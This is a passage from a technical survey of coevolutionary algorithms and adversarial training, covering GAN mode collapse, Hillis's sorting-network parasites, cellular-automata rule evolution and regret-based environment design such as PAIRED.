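Recent work on running times has begun to address this for simple games. *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) studies a game with *n* rounds. In each round, a challenger sets one of that round's two problems and a responder answers it. If the answer is wrong, the players swap roles. The responder at the end wins, so a player who starts as responder and always answers correctly can't lose. A perfect strategy needs the right answer to all 2*n* problems, but a single game tests only *n* of them.

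Their algorithm, Tournament UMDA, has one population. It records what share of the population would make each move, draws new strategies from those shares, plays them in pairs and uses the winners to update the shares. It also adds random moves, mainly where the shares are still split between moves. Benford and Lehre prove that, with suitable settings, the algorithm is very likely to find a perfect strategy within a number of games that grows no faster than *n*² log³ *n*. The best previous bound was *n*⁵ log² *n*. In their experiments, the random moves cut the average from about 106,000 games to about 55,000.

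They also prove that an evolutionary algorithm that tests candidates only against random opponents will almost certainly need exponential time. Suppose a player makes one mistake with *k* rounds left and then plays perfectly. A random opponent answers each problem correctly half the time, and its first wrong answer returns the responder's role to the player. The player therefore loses only if the opponent answers all *k* problems correctly, which has probability 1/2*ᵏ*. With 20 rounds left, that is about one in a million, so the mistake has almost no effect on selection. Evolving opponents get better at answering, so early mistakes become more likely to lose the game.

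### Does the algorithm keep what it finds?

Many algorithms have no archive, so mutation can destroy a solution before the designer stops the run. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, worked out when this is likely. They consider strict equilibria, in which any player who changes strategy alone does worse. Their algorithms have two populations and build each new generation by repeatedly selecting one member of each population and mutating both.

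An algorithm is stable at *γ* if, once more than a share *γ* of all possible pairings between the two populations are at the equilibrium, the share at the equilibrium stays above *γ* for a time exponential in the population size. The probability that it falls back to *γ* sooner must be exponentially small in the population size. Let *q* be the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged.

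If *q* is below *γ*, no selection method can make the algorithm stable, because mutation would alter too many of the copies even if selection picked the equilibrium pair every time. The proof assumes that the game has a single solution, that strategies are sufficiently long strings of bits, and that mutation treats every position, both bit values and both sides alike.

The requirement is stricter for a particular algorithm. One of those they study draws two pairs at random. It selects the first pair if neither of its members would do worse than its counterpart from the second pair when playing against the other member of the first. Otherwise it selects the second pair. For games with a single designated strict equilibrium, this algorithm is stable if

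*q* > 1/(3√*γ* − 2*γ*)²

At *γ* = 1/2, the probability *q* that mutation leaves both members unchanged must be about 80%. A common default in evolutionary computation is to flip one bit per string on average, which gives a *q* of about 14% for long strings. Benford and Lehre prove that when selection chooses between two candidates on each side and *q* is below 25%, the equilibrium soon almost disappears from large populations of long strings.

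Stronger selection allows more mutation. Another algorithm tests several candidates against a sample of opponents and picks the one whose worst result is best. With ten candidates and ten opponents, *q* only has to exceed about 50.1% at *γ* = 1/2, which is close to the theoretical limit of 50%. This result applies only to zero-sum games, so the comparison with the first algorithm is not exact.

Benford and Lehre tested both algorithms on three zero-sum games, with populations of 10,000 and 25 runs for each combination of *γ* and *q*. In every game, the observed boundary between stable and unstable runs fell within the limits they had proved. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the first algorithm evolved its own mutation rate, and the rate settled just below a similar threshold.

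For zero-sum games with one solution, a guarantee of stability and a bound on the time to reach the equilibrium together also bound the players' long-run regret, which is how much more they could have earned per round with the best fixed choices in hindsight. If the time to reach the equilibrium grows only moderately with population size, the bound on regret shrinks exponentially.

These guarantees don't cover a newly discovered equilibrium. For the first algorithm, the formula requires a *q* above 100% whenever *γ* is less than a quarter, and a new equilibrium starts with a far smaller share of the pairings than that. Benford and Lehre saw equilibria survive from very small shares in some games, but they leave designing algorithms that guarantee this to future work. The theorems also don't apply to rock-paper-scissors or the example with A, B and C, because an equilibrium that requires a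 mix is never strict.

### Is a faulty solution concept the only cause?

Ficici's thesis explains cycling and overspecialisation well. In the cube contest, the algorithm selected creatures for beating the current champion, and the motionless creature that disabled one rival did well by that measure. A solution concept that counted results against many opponents would have rejected it. But Service reports that solution concepts without monotonicity are expected to produce some of the known failures even when implemented correctly.

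Disengagement is harder to explain this way. In Benford and Lehre's game of challenges and answers, a perfect strategy has the highest average score against random opponents, so the algorithm is searching for the solution the designer wants. The search still fails, because slightly worse strategies score almost as well. Ficici's defenders could reply that a rigorous solution concept must also define a good test, and that random opponents are poor tests. But that extends the concept from what counts as a solution to how the algorithm searches for one, and almost any failure could then count as support for the thesis.

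A solution concept can be precise and still be the wrong one, as mediocre stable states show. In the game between the teacher and the student, easy questions with basic knowledge are a strict Nash equilibrium, and so are hard questions with full knowledge. An algorithm that implements the Nash concept perfectly may return either. Benford and Lehre's conditions for keeping an equilibrium apply equally to both, so a well-chosen mutation rate could preserve the worse one.

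No solution concept can correct a false entry in the payoff table. Suppose a fourth candidate, X, crashes every test program, as the evolved player did in the five-in-a-row tournament, and the table records these crashes as scores of 10, 10 and 10. X then has the highest average and the best worst case. Because it dominates A, B and C, it is also the Nash equilibrium strategy and the only member of the Pareto-optimal set. It also satisfies the strict concept that had no solution before. If a designer adopts a better concept but doesn't correct the flawed scoring rules, the algorithm will still select X, and an archive with a guarantee of progress may replace A, B and C with X.

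## Is mode collapse in generative adversarial networks the same failure?

The designer of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, knows what counts as a solution, which is a program that makes new images with the same variety as a collection of real ones. But she trains the program against an opponent that is also learning, and the program often ends up making only a few of the kinds of image in the collection. This failure is called mode collapse, where a mode is one of those kinds, such as a particular digit in a set of handwritten numbers.

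### Two networks with one objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They trained two neural networks together. The generator, *G*, turns random numbers, *z*, into an image. The discriminator, *D*, takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

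*V* = average of log *D*(*x*) over real images *x* + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over generated images

If images of some kind make up a share *p* of the real data and a share *g* of the generator's output, the best possible discriminator gives them a probability of *p*/(*p* + *g*) of being real. Against that discriminator, *V* reaches its minimum of −log 4, or about −1.39, only when the generator's output matches the data exactly. The discriminator then gives every image a probability of one half.

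This is a minimax solution, the best the generator can do if the discriminator always gives its best reply. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training finds it if both networks can represent any function and the discriminator reaches its optimum before each small change to the generator. Training the discriminator that far would take too much computation, so in their experiments they alternated between one update to the discriminator and one to the generator.

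### Why collapse pays

Suppose that only ten images are possible, one for each digit, and that they are equally common in the real data. At some point in training, the discriminator gives 7s a 55% chance of being real and every other digit 50%. A generator that makes all ten equally often averages 50.5%, while one that makes only 7s gets 55%. As long as the discriminator stays the same, the generator scores highest by making only 7s.

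The discriminator then learns to reject 7s. If it reaches its optimum, it puts the probability that a 7 is real at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, and the probability for every other digit at 100%. The generator now does better with any other digit, so it may switch to 3s, and the discriminator then has to learn to reject those.

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues compare this chase to rock-paper-scissors. They trained a small GAN on points that formed eight tight clusters around a circle. The generator put almost all its points in one cluster at a time, and it moved from cluster to cluster without ever settling.

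Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, explain why the outputs don't spread out again. The discriminator judges each image separately, so its feedback to the generator doesn't reflect how similar the images are to each other. Both networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that most improves the score. Once all the outputs are identical, the feedback pushes them all the same way, so it can't separate them.

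### A GAN with one number on each side

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduced a GAN to two numbers. Every real data point is 0, and the generator always outputs the same number, *θ*. The discriminator gives a point *x* the score *ψx*, so *ψ* is the slope of a straight line. If higher scores mean more realistic (Mescheder and colleagues use the opposite sign), the simplest version of the loss gives

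*θ̇* = *ψ*

*ψ̇* = −*θ*

The generator moves its point toward higher scores, and the discriminator tilts its line to lower that point's score. The solution is *θ* = *ψ* = 0, but training never reaches it. The rate of change of *θ*² + *ψ*² is 2*θψ* − 2*ψθ*, which is zero, so the two numbers circle the solution at a constant distance. The original GAN loss multiplies the rates of change of *θ* and *ψ* by the same factor, which changes the speed but not the path.

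Suppose the generator starts at 1 and the discriminator's line is flat. The line tilts against positive numbers, and the generator moves towards 0. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so it overshoots to −1. The line then tilts the other way and the process repeats in reverse.

A computer has to take steps of some size, which can move the numbers away from the solution. If both numbers change at the same time in steps of 0.1, *θ*² + *ψ*² grows by 1% per step, so the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step and 64% in 100 steps. Rock-paper-scissors populations with separate generations spiral outwards in a similar way. If the two networks take turns instead, they settle into a steady cycle but still don't converge.

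Nothing pushes the discriminator's line to become flat, so even if the generator is exactly right, any remaining slope pushes the generator away again. Mescheder and colleagues analysed a gradient penalty, which lowers the discriminator's score for having a steep slope. It adds −*γψ* to the second equation, where *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. With steps of 0.1, a *γ* slightly above 0.1 is enough to reverse the outward drift. With a *γ* of 0.5, a run that starts at *θ* = 1 and *ψ* = 0 is, after 100 steps, about 14% as far from the solution as it was at the start.

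The example explains cycling but can't show mode collapse, because its data have only one mode, so a generator with one output is correct. There is some evidence that the two problems are connected. When Mescheder and colleagues trained full-sized GANs on photographs, training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse, and adding a gradient penalty on real images made training stable. Their proof for more general GANs covers only training that starts close to the solution.

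### Counterparts in coevolution

Most of the failures of competing populations have a counterpart in GANs:

| Failure in coevolution | Counterpart in a GAN |
|---|---|
| Cycling | The generator keeps moving from one mode to another |
| Forgetting | The discriminator accepts old fakes that it used to reject |
| Disengagement | The discriminator rejects every fake with near certainty, and the generator gets almost no useful feedback |
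| Overspecialisation | The generator makes only what the current discriminator accepts most readily |
| Mediocre stable state | Training settles on output with too little variety, which the discriminator cannot detect |

*Signal Propagation in a Gradient-Based and Evolutionary Learning System* (2021) likens overspecialisation and disengagement in coevolutionary algorithms to the problems of GAN training, and reports that others have attributed them to a lack of diversity.

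Discriminators forget much as prey do when they no longer meet chasers. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) tracked a discriminator's scores as the generator's output moved. The discriminator gave low scores to the region where the fakes currently were and higher scores elsewhere, including regions that earlier fakes had occupied, so the generator could return to producing fakes like the earlier ones.

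In a GAN, the counterpart of disengagement is less complete, because the generator still gets some feedback. Suppose the discriminator gives a fake a 1% chance of being real (*D* = 0.01). If the generator then raises the discriminator's raw score (the number it converts into a probability) by a small amount, log(1 − *D*) changes by only 0.01 times that amount. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log *D* instead, which changes by 0.99 times the amount. This keeps the same solution but gives the generator much stronger feedback early in training.

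No such change could help a population of hosts that all score zero, because selection uses only the scores. A gradient also shows which small changes to an image would make it more convincing, so a generator can learn from a discriminator that catches every fake. But gradient descent moves in small steps, whereas a mutation can occasionally produce something quite different.

Another difference is that an ordinary GAN has a single network on each side, with no population in which old strategies might survive. Variety in a coevolving population helps the search, and the designer may need only one good candidate at the end. Variety in a generator's outputs is part of what the designer wants, so a generator that makes only one perfect face has failed, even though a search for sorting networks succeeds if every member of the population is the same perfect network.

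Finally, the real images do not evolve. They tie the discriminator's task to something outside the contest, so the two networks have less freedom than a pair of tag players to settle into behavior unrelated to the designer's aim. They also give the designer a fixed standard for judging the result.

### Measuring variety

Looking at samples is a poor way to detect missing modes, because a generator that leaves out the difficult ones may make better-looking images. Researchers therefore often test generators on data sets with a known number of modes. Stacked MNIST combines three handwritten digits into one colour image, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Metz and colleagues generated 25,600 images, used a separate network to identify the digits, and counted the combinations that appeared at least once.

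This count can overstate the generator's diversity, because a combination that appears once counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. Researchers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how unevenly the generator uses the 1,000 modes. It is 0 if all are equally common and about 6.9 if only one appears. Multiplying 1,000 by *e*^(−KL) gives the effective number of modes, which is the number of equally common modes that would have the same divergence.

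Photographs of faces have no list of modes to count, so Arora and Zhang (2017) used the birthday paradox in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. More generally, duplicates become likely once a sample is about as large as the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang generated batches of images, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and checked these by eye for near-duplicates.

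For a standard GAN trained on celebrity faces, a batch of about 400 generated faces had at least an even chance of containing duplicates. This suggests that the generator could make fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, which is less than the roughly 200,000 photographs in its training data. Another design needed batches of 1,000 to reach the same chance of duplicates, which suggests about a million distinct faces. For a GAN trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, the batch size needed was 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars and for frogs.

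The test can mislead if a generator makes one image very often. A generator that made the same face 10% of the time would soon repeat itself, no matter how varied its other faces were. But Arora and Zhang point out that such uneven output would also be a failure.

### Early remedies

Metz and colleagues introduced a method called unrolling, which computes how the discriminator would change over its next few updates and adjusts the generator to do well against that later version. The generator then gains less by making only 7s, because the discriminator would soon reject them. On data with eight clusters, an unrolled GAN quickly learned to cover them all.

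On Stacked MNIST, they deliberately used small networks, since reasonably large ones found all 1,000 modes anyway. The effective numbers in this table follow from their average KL divergences:

| Discriminator | Unrolling steps | Modes found | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter size | 0 | 31 | 2.5 |
| Quarter size | 10 | 327 | 9.5 |
| Half size | 0 | 628 | 76 |
| Half size | 10 | 817 | 239 |

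Unrolling helped in both cases, but the smaller GAN's output was still about as concentrated as if it had used only nine or ten modes. Computation per training step also grows in proportion to the number of unrolling steps.

They also tried something like a hall of fame, training the generator against several past discriminators at once. Using the most recent ones did not visibly help. Using five discriminators saved at longer intervals made training less stable, and when the gaps were long enough, the generator's output left the region of the data altogether. Metz and colleagues suspect that the generator exploited places where the old discriminators, which were no longer being trained, were inaccurate. Nolfi and Floreano's robots had benefited from past opponents, but those robots could not use gradients to search for an old opponent's mistakes.

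Salimans and colleagues introduced minibatch discrimination, in which the discriminator still classifies each image but also receives measurements of how similar it is to others in the same batch. The discriminator can then detect that a batch of near-identical 7s is generated, even if each 7 is convincing on its own. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) replaced these measurements with a simpler one, the standard deviation of the image features across the batch. On Stacked MNIST, this raised the number of modes from 857 to only 881.

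The original GAN loss can give the generator little guidance when real and generated images don't overlap. The Wasserstein GAN, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead uses a loss based on how far the generated images would have to move to match the real ones, and it limits how steep the discriminator can be. Training would converge if the discriminator reached its optimum before every generator update. Mescheder and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of discriminator updates, as in normal use, it generally does not converge in their two-number example, although a version with a gradient penalty has worked well in practice.

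Other researchers went back to using populations of generators and discriminators. In spatial coevolution, the networks occupy the cells of a grid and train against their neighbours, so different parts of the grid can preserve different strategies. *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs* (2018) tested the simplest form of a coevolutionary framework on data with two clusters. Even when both of the generator's clusters started in the same place, which is mode collapse, coevolution usually separated them and found the right positions. It succeeded more often than the best gradient-based method in the comparison.

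Results on images were more modest. *Coevolution of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) evolved populations of generators and discriminators, including their structure, on handwritten digits. The discriminators never became so strong that learning stopped, and the output always had some variety. But the method only partly solved mode collapse and did not match the best GANs of the time.

### R3GAN and after

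Many GANs came to rely on such tricks, but Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argue that a better loss makes them unnecessary. With the original loss, the discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones, and a single boundary may be enough. The generator can then fool it by moving all its images just across that boundary, even if they all end up in the same place.

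Their model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one. This in effect keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't do well by leaving some of them out. Sun and colleagues had earlier shown that the original loss has exponentially many bad local minima, where modes are missing but every small change makes the loss worse, while the relativistic loss has none.

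That doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the solution, and Huang and colleagues prove that it sometimes fails to with the relativistic loss alone. They therefore added gradient penalties on both real and generated images. With both penalties, a small network trained on Stacked MNIST produced 693 of the 1,000 modes using the original loss and all 1,000 using the relativistic loss. Training failed with either loss when the penalty applied only to real images.

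They then built a larger network and compared it with other models on the same data. Again, the effective numbers follow from the KL divergences:

| Model | Modes found | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early image GAN | 99 | 33 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 657 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 959 | 482 |
| PacGAN, which judges several images together | 992 | 756 |
| DDGAN, a hybrid of GAN and diffusion model | 1,000 | 931 |
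| R3GAN | 1,000 | 971 |

These models differ in more than their loss, so the comparison with the small network is better evidence for the loss itself.

R3GAN still misses much of the variety in real photographs. Recall measures how much of that variety a model reproduces, from 0 to 1. On one set of faces, R3GAN scored 0.49 and StyleGAN2 scored 0.43. On small pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, R3GAN scored 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 that many diffusion models score. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested it on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text.

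Speed is one reason to keep using adversarial training. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it gradually, often over dozens of passes through a network, while R3GAN needs only one. Some researchers now combine the two approaches. *GAS* (2025) uses R3GAN's loss to train a solver, the part of a diffusion system that computes the path from noise to image in a limited number of steps.

However, *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026), which discusses GANs as single-pass image generators, still describes mode collapse as the main concern with adversarial training. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) notes that a generator can also cover every mode but lose the variety within each one. For example, a generator that drew only one version of each digit could get a perfect score on Stacked MNIST.

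### Gaming or failed optimisation?

The full objective penalises mode collapse, because it assumes that the discriminator gives its best reply to the generator. In the example with ten digits, a generator that makes only 7s has a *V* of −0.34 against the best discriminator, while one that makes all ten has −1.39, and lower is better for the generator. Collapse looks like specification gaming if we consider only the current discriminator.

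On this view, the training procedure causes mode collapse. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs describes the minimax solution as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, so the generator should take the discriminator's response into account. An ordinary update treats the discriminator as fixed. Unrolling accounts for some of the response without changing the goal, and it reduced collapse.

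*A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) gives simple examples in which collapse results from steps that are too large or from a discriminator whose slope changes suddenly. These examples also suggest failed optimisation, although the paper calls it a mystery how collapse happens in practice.

But no real discriminator gives the best possible reply, because its size is limited. Arora and colleagues showed earlier that a generator can come very close to the best achievable score with surprisingly few images, a number that grows only slightly faster than the size of the discriminator. Better optimisation would not reliably remove this kind of collapse, since the discriminator can barely distinguish those few images from the full range of data. Arora and Zhang call this a "loophole", and it is much closer to specification gaming.

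They tested whether generators use the loophole by training GANs that differed only in the size of the discriminator. The variety of faces grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off, as the theory would suggest. They describe the test as crude, and a larger discriminator may also change how training proceeds. Metz and colleagues found that unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small, and suggest that unrolling effectively increases the discriminator's capacity. If so, its success is less clear evidence that failed optimisation causes mode collapse.

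Mode collapse seems to be two problems with the same name. A generator that jumps from one mode to the next has failed to optimise an objective that would penalise the jumping, and this is very similar to cycling in coevolution. A generator that settles on limited variety because the discriminator cannot detect the missing variety is gaming the discriminator.

*Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026) describes a GAN that had trouble with both an adversarial measure and a fixed one. The GAN generates pictures of bacterial colonies from the bacteria's DNA. At first, the generator produced only black images, which did well because the discriminator had not yet learned to give useful feedback. The developers then added a fixed penalty for pixel-by-pixel differences from the real picture. With this penalty, the generator produced the same average colony for every strain and antibiotic, since an average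 is never very far from any real picture. The developers solved this by giving the discriminator the strain and antibiotic, so that it could reject a realistic colony that did not match them.

Image generators can also collapse when trained without a discriminator. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that image models trained by reinforcement learning come to produce similar faces and camera angles.

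## When does an adversary make solutions more robust?

A GAN's discriminator both opposes the generator and judges its images, so the generator can gain from anything the discriminator fails to detect. The two jobs can also be separated, so that the opponent only chooses the tests while a fixed rule that neither side can change marks the answers. The sorting network experiment that brought coevolution into computing worked this way.

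### Why sorting networks are easy to check

Each comparison in a sorting network looks at two positions in the list and swaps their numbers if they are out of order. The sequence of comparisons doesn't depend on the numbers, so hardware can make several at once. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) lists graphics processors and switching networks among the uses of sorting networks.

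The smallest network for four numbers makes five comparisons. It compares positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. If the list is 3, 1, 4, 2, the first two comparisons turn it into 1, 3, 2, 4. The next two change nothing, and the last one produces 1, 2, 3, 4.

Lists of 0s and 1s are enough to test a sorting network completely, so a full test for 16 numbers takes 2¹⁶ (65,536) lists, rather than one for each of the about 21 trillion orders in which 16 different numbers can appear.

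Most of these tests are easy. Without its last comparison, the four-number network still sorts 12 of the 16 lists of 0s and 1s. It fails only on the four lists with exactly one 1 in positions 1 and 2 and exactly one in positions 3 and 4, so a random test has a one in four chance of exposing the fault. Faults in larger networks can be much harder to find.

### Hillis's parasites

In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) looked for short networks that sort 16 numbers. He placed 65,536 candidate networks, each with 60 to 120 comparisons, on a grid and let them mate with others nearby. At first, the program scored each network on a random sample of lists, and the better half of the population supplied the next generation.

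Hillis noticed two problems. The population got stuck on a few decent designs, and after the first few generations almost every network passed almost every test, so the scores were little help in telling which networks were better.

He then added a second population, the parasites, on the same grid. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list the network at its location failed to sort. If a network fails on 66 of the 65,536 lists, or about one in a thousand, 15 random lists would reveal a fault only about 1.5% of the time, while a parasite that contains one of the 66 reveals it every time. That parasite leaves more offspring, so the list spreads until the networks can sort it, and then other lists spread instead.

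These are the fewest comparisons that people and Hillis's two methods needed:

| Network for 16 numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969, the best known when Hillis wrote | 60 |
| Evolved with random tests | 65 |
| Evolved with parasites | 61 |

Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives only the best result for each method and does not say how many runs he made. In *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, Casas (2015) criticises the lack of tables and graphs comparing different versions, and calls Hillis's observations intuitive and loose.

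The comparison was also uneven. Runs with random tests lasted up to 5,000 generations, while some with parasites lasted tens of thousands, though each generation with parasites took less computation. Hillis had tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but he described only the version with parasites in detail, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required an opponent.

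Hillis also started the search with networks that already contained 32 comparisons shared by most of the best known designs. That is more than half of the comparisons in a 60-comparison network.

Cartlidge's later experiments suggest that the benefit depends on virulence and population size. How the program matches networks with tests also matters. *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* (2024) found that random groupings maintained far fewer perfect networks than the other matching methods in the study.

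### A task on which coevolution first lost

Several groups tried coevolution on a version of Yo and de Jong's majority task with 149 cells instead of nine. Each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of three neighbours on each side, so a rule is a table of 128 outputs, one for each pattern of seven cells. Nobody can test a rule on all 2¹⁴⁹ possible rows of cells, but the correct answer for any row is easy to find by counting.

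*Coevolving Cellular Automata* (Paredis, 1997) showed how coevolution can go wrong here. The tests swung between rows of mostly 0s and rows of mostly 1s, while the rules swung between always answering 0 and always answering 1. Paredis got much better results by replacing the evolving rows with random ones.

Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolutionary Learning*, then reported a large improvement on the best known rules. Their best rule classified about 86% of random rows correctly. They combined coevolution with resource sharing and attributed the success to coevolution.

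Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield, in *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, tested this explanation with 50 runs of each of three methods. The table gives the share of runs that produced a rule at or above each level of accuracy:

| Method | 70% accuracy | 75% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evolution | 29% | 18% | 6% |
| Resource sharing only | 43% | 37% | 10% |
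| Resource sharing and coevolution | 47% | 45% | 27% |

They did not test coevolution by itself because it had never reached 70% in earlier experiments, which was worse than ordinary evolution. They concluded that resource sharing was the main cause of the improvement. That fits the results at 70%, where coevolution added little. But at 80%, coevolution added more than resource sharing did, so it may have helped mainly with finding the very best rules.

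Wolz and de Oliveira later combined several evolutionary techniques to find a few thousand rules better than the best then known (*Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*).

### Tests that target a shortcut

In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell got much better results from coevolution on the same task and identified a reason.

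Evolution on this task often settles on a shortcut called block expansion. Such a rule answers 0 unless the row contains a long block of 1s, which then spreads over the whole row (or the same with 0s and 1s swapped). The shortcut often works because long blocks of 1s are more common in rows with a majority of 1s. Its accuracy is 55% to 72% on random rows, most of which are close to an even split. Better rules usually reach at least 72%. They use what Pagie and Mitchell call particle strategies, in which larger patterns in the row interact.

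Pagie and Mitchell placed 900 rules and 900 rows on a grid. They scored each rule on the nine nearest rows, and each row only on the rule at its own location. A row scored points only if it defeated that rule, and it scored more the further it was from an even split, as with the Φ function.

They compared three ways of supplying the tests, using the same number of evaluations and 100 runs for each:

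| Source of the tests | Runs that found a particle strategy | Average accuracy of the best particle rules |
|---|---|---|
| New random rows each generation | 2 | Not reported |
| Evolving rows | 86 | 76% |
| Evolving number of 1s, arranged at random | 23 | 80% |

The evolving rows defeated block expansion by including deceptive blocks. For example, a row with only 30 ones might have ten of them side by side, and a block-expanding rule would answer 1 even though most of the cells are 0s. Such rows are rare in a random sample, so a rule that relies on this shortcut can score well on random tests. When deceptive rows became common, selection favoured rules that did not use block expansion.

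The third version in the table prevented deceptive blocks from evolving. It found particle strategies much less often, but those it found were more accurate on random rows. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the rows kept evolving to expose weaknesses in the particle strategies too, so the rules adapted to unusual cases and did somewhat worse on ordinary ones.

Which version is better therefore depends partly on how many runs a designer can do. Eight runs of the third version would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one particle strategy. A single run with evolving rows has a similar chance, but its result would probably be less accurate.

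### Paying an adversary for regret

In reinforcement learning, an adversary can design the whole task. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to reach a goal in simulated mazes. The designer specified only what could vary, such as the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent, and a second program, the adversary, chose those positions.

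In minimax training, the adversary gains whatever the agent loses, so it can do best by building a maze with the goal walled off. Every agent then scores 0, and the two sides are disengaged. Choosing the agent with the best worst-case score doesn't help either, because every agent's worst score is 0 as long as one impossible maze is allowed.

Dennis and colleagues instead paid the adversary for regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own:

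regret = max over *π*′ of *U*(*π*′, *θ*) − *U*(*π*, *θ*)

Here *θ* is the maze, *π* is the agent's policy, *π*′ is any possible policy, and *U* is the score a policy gets in that maze. In these invented examples, reaching the goal quickly earns a higher score:

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Adversary's minimax reward | Adversary's regret reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.05 |
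| One wall in the way | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Long, winding path | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax reward is the same for the last three mazes. Regret is highest for the easiest maze that the agent fails, so once the agent learns to walk around a wall, the adversary gains by building a harder maze.

Minimising worst-case regret also selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and successes score well above failures. Suppose successes score between 0.8 and 1 and failures between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds in every solvable maze never has a regret above 0.2, while one that fails in any solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.7 there. Dennis and colleagues prove that the result holds whenever the gap between success and failure scores is larger than the range of scores within either.

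### The second agent

The best possible score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, to estimate it. The adversary and the antagonist both receive the antagonist's score minus the main agent's score as their reward, and the main agent receives the negative of that difference.

They tested the trained agents on two difficult mazes that a person had designed. With ten attempts in each maze for each of five training runs, the success rates were:

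| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED did best, though its agents still failed most of the time. It also helped with a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary could apply forces to the joints. Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, it kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task possible.

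The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If neither agent can solve a maze, the estimated regret is zero, even if the maze is solvable and would teach the main agent something useful. Both agents learn from the same mazes, so they may well have the same gaps in their skills.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the main agent minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible. They acknowledge that training several agents at once may not converge. Without assuming the best joint response, they can guarantee only that at equilibrium the main agent does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

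Chance can also inflate the regret estimate. In the experiments, each agent attempted each maze several times, and the program subtracted the main agent's average score from the antagonist's best score. Dennis and colleagues found that this made the reward less noisy. But suppose a maze had a door that opened at random half the time, so that no policy could succeed more often than that. An agent that succeeded half the time would have zero true regret. With four attempts, however, an equally good antagonist would succeed at least once 94% of the time, and the estimated regret would average 0.44. The mazes in the study had no such doors, but a designer who allowed them would be rewarding the adversary for building tasks that depend on luck.

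### Environments written by language models

A language model can write a whole environment as a program, which gives an adversary much more to vary than the positions of walls. OMNI-EPIC (Faldor and colleagues, 2025) generates environments this way. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the policies for solving them.

In each round, the model writes several new versions of the latest policy, and the program keeps the one that does best in the latest environment. The program then tests every stored policy in every stored environment and computes the mix of policies with the highest worst-case success rate, much as policy-space response oracles do. Finally, the model writes several new environments, and the program keeps the one in which this mix does worst.

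This is a minimax adversary, so its objective favors writing impossible environments. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent that with handwritten code that checks whether a task is feasible, and they suggest regret as a possible improvement. The checks are specific to each domain, so a designer would have to write new ones to use the method elsewhere.

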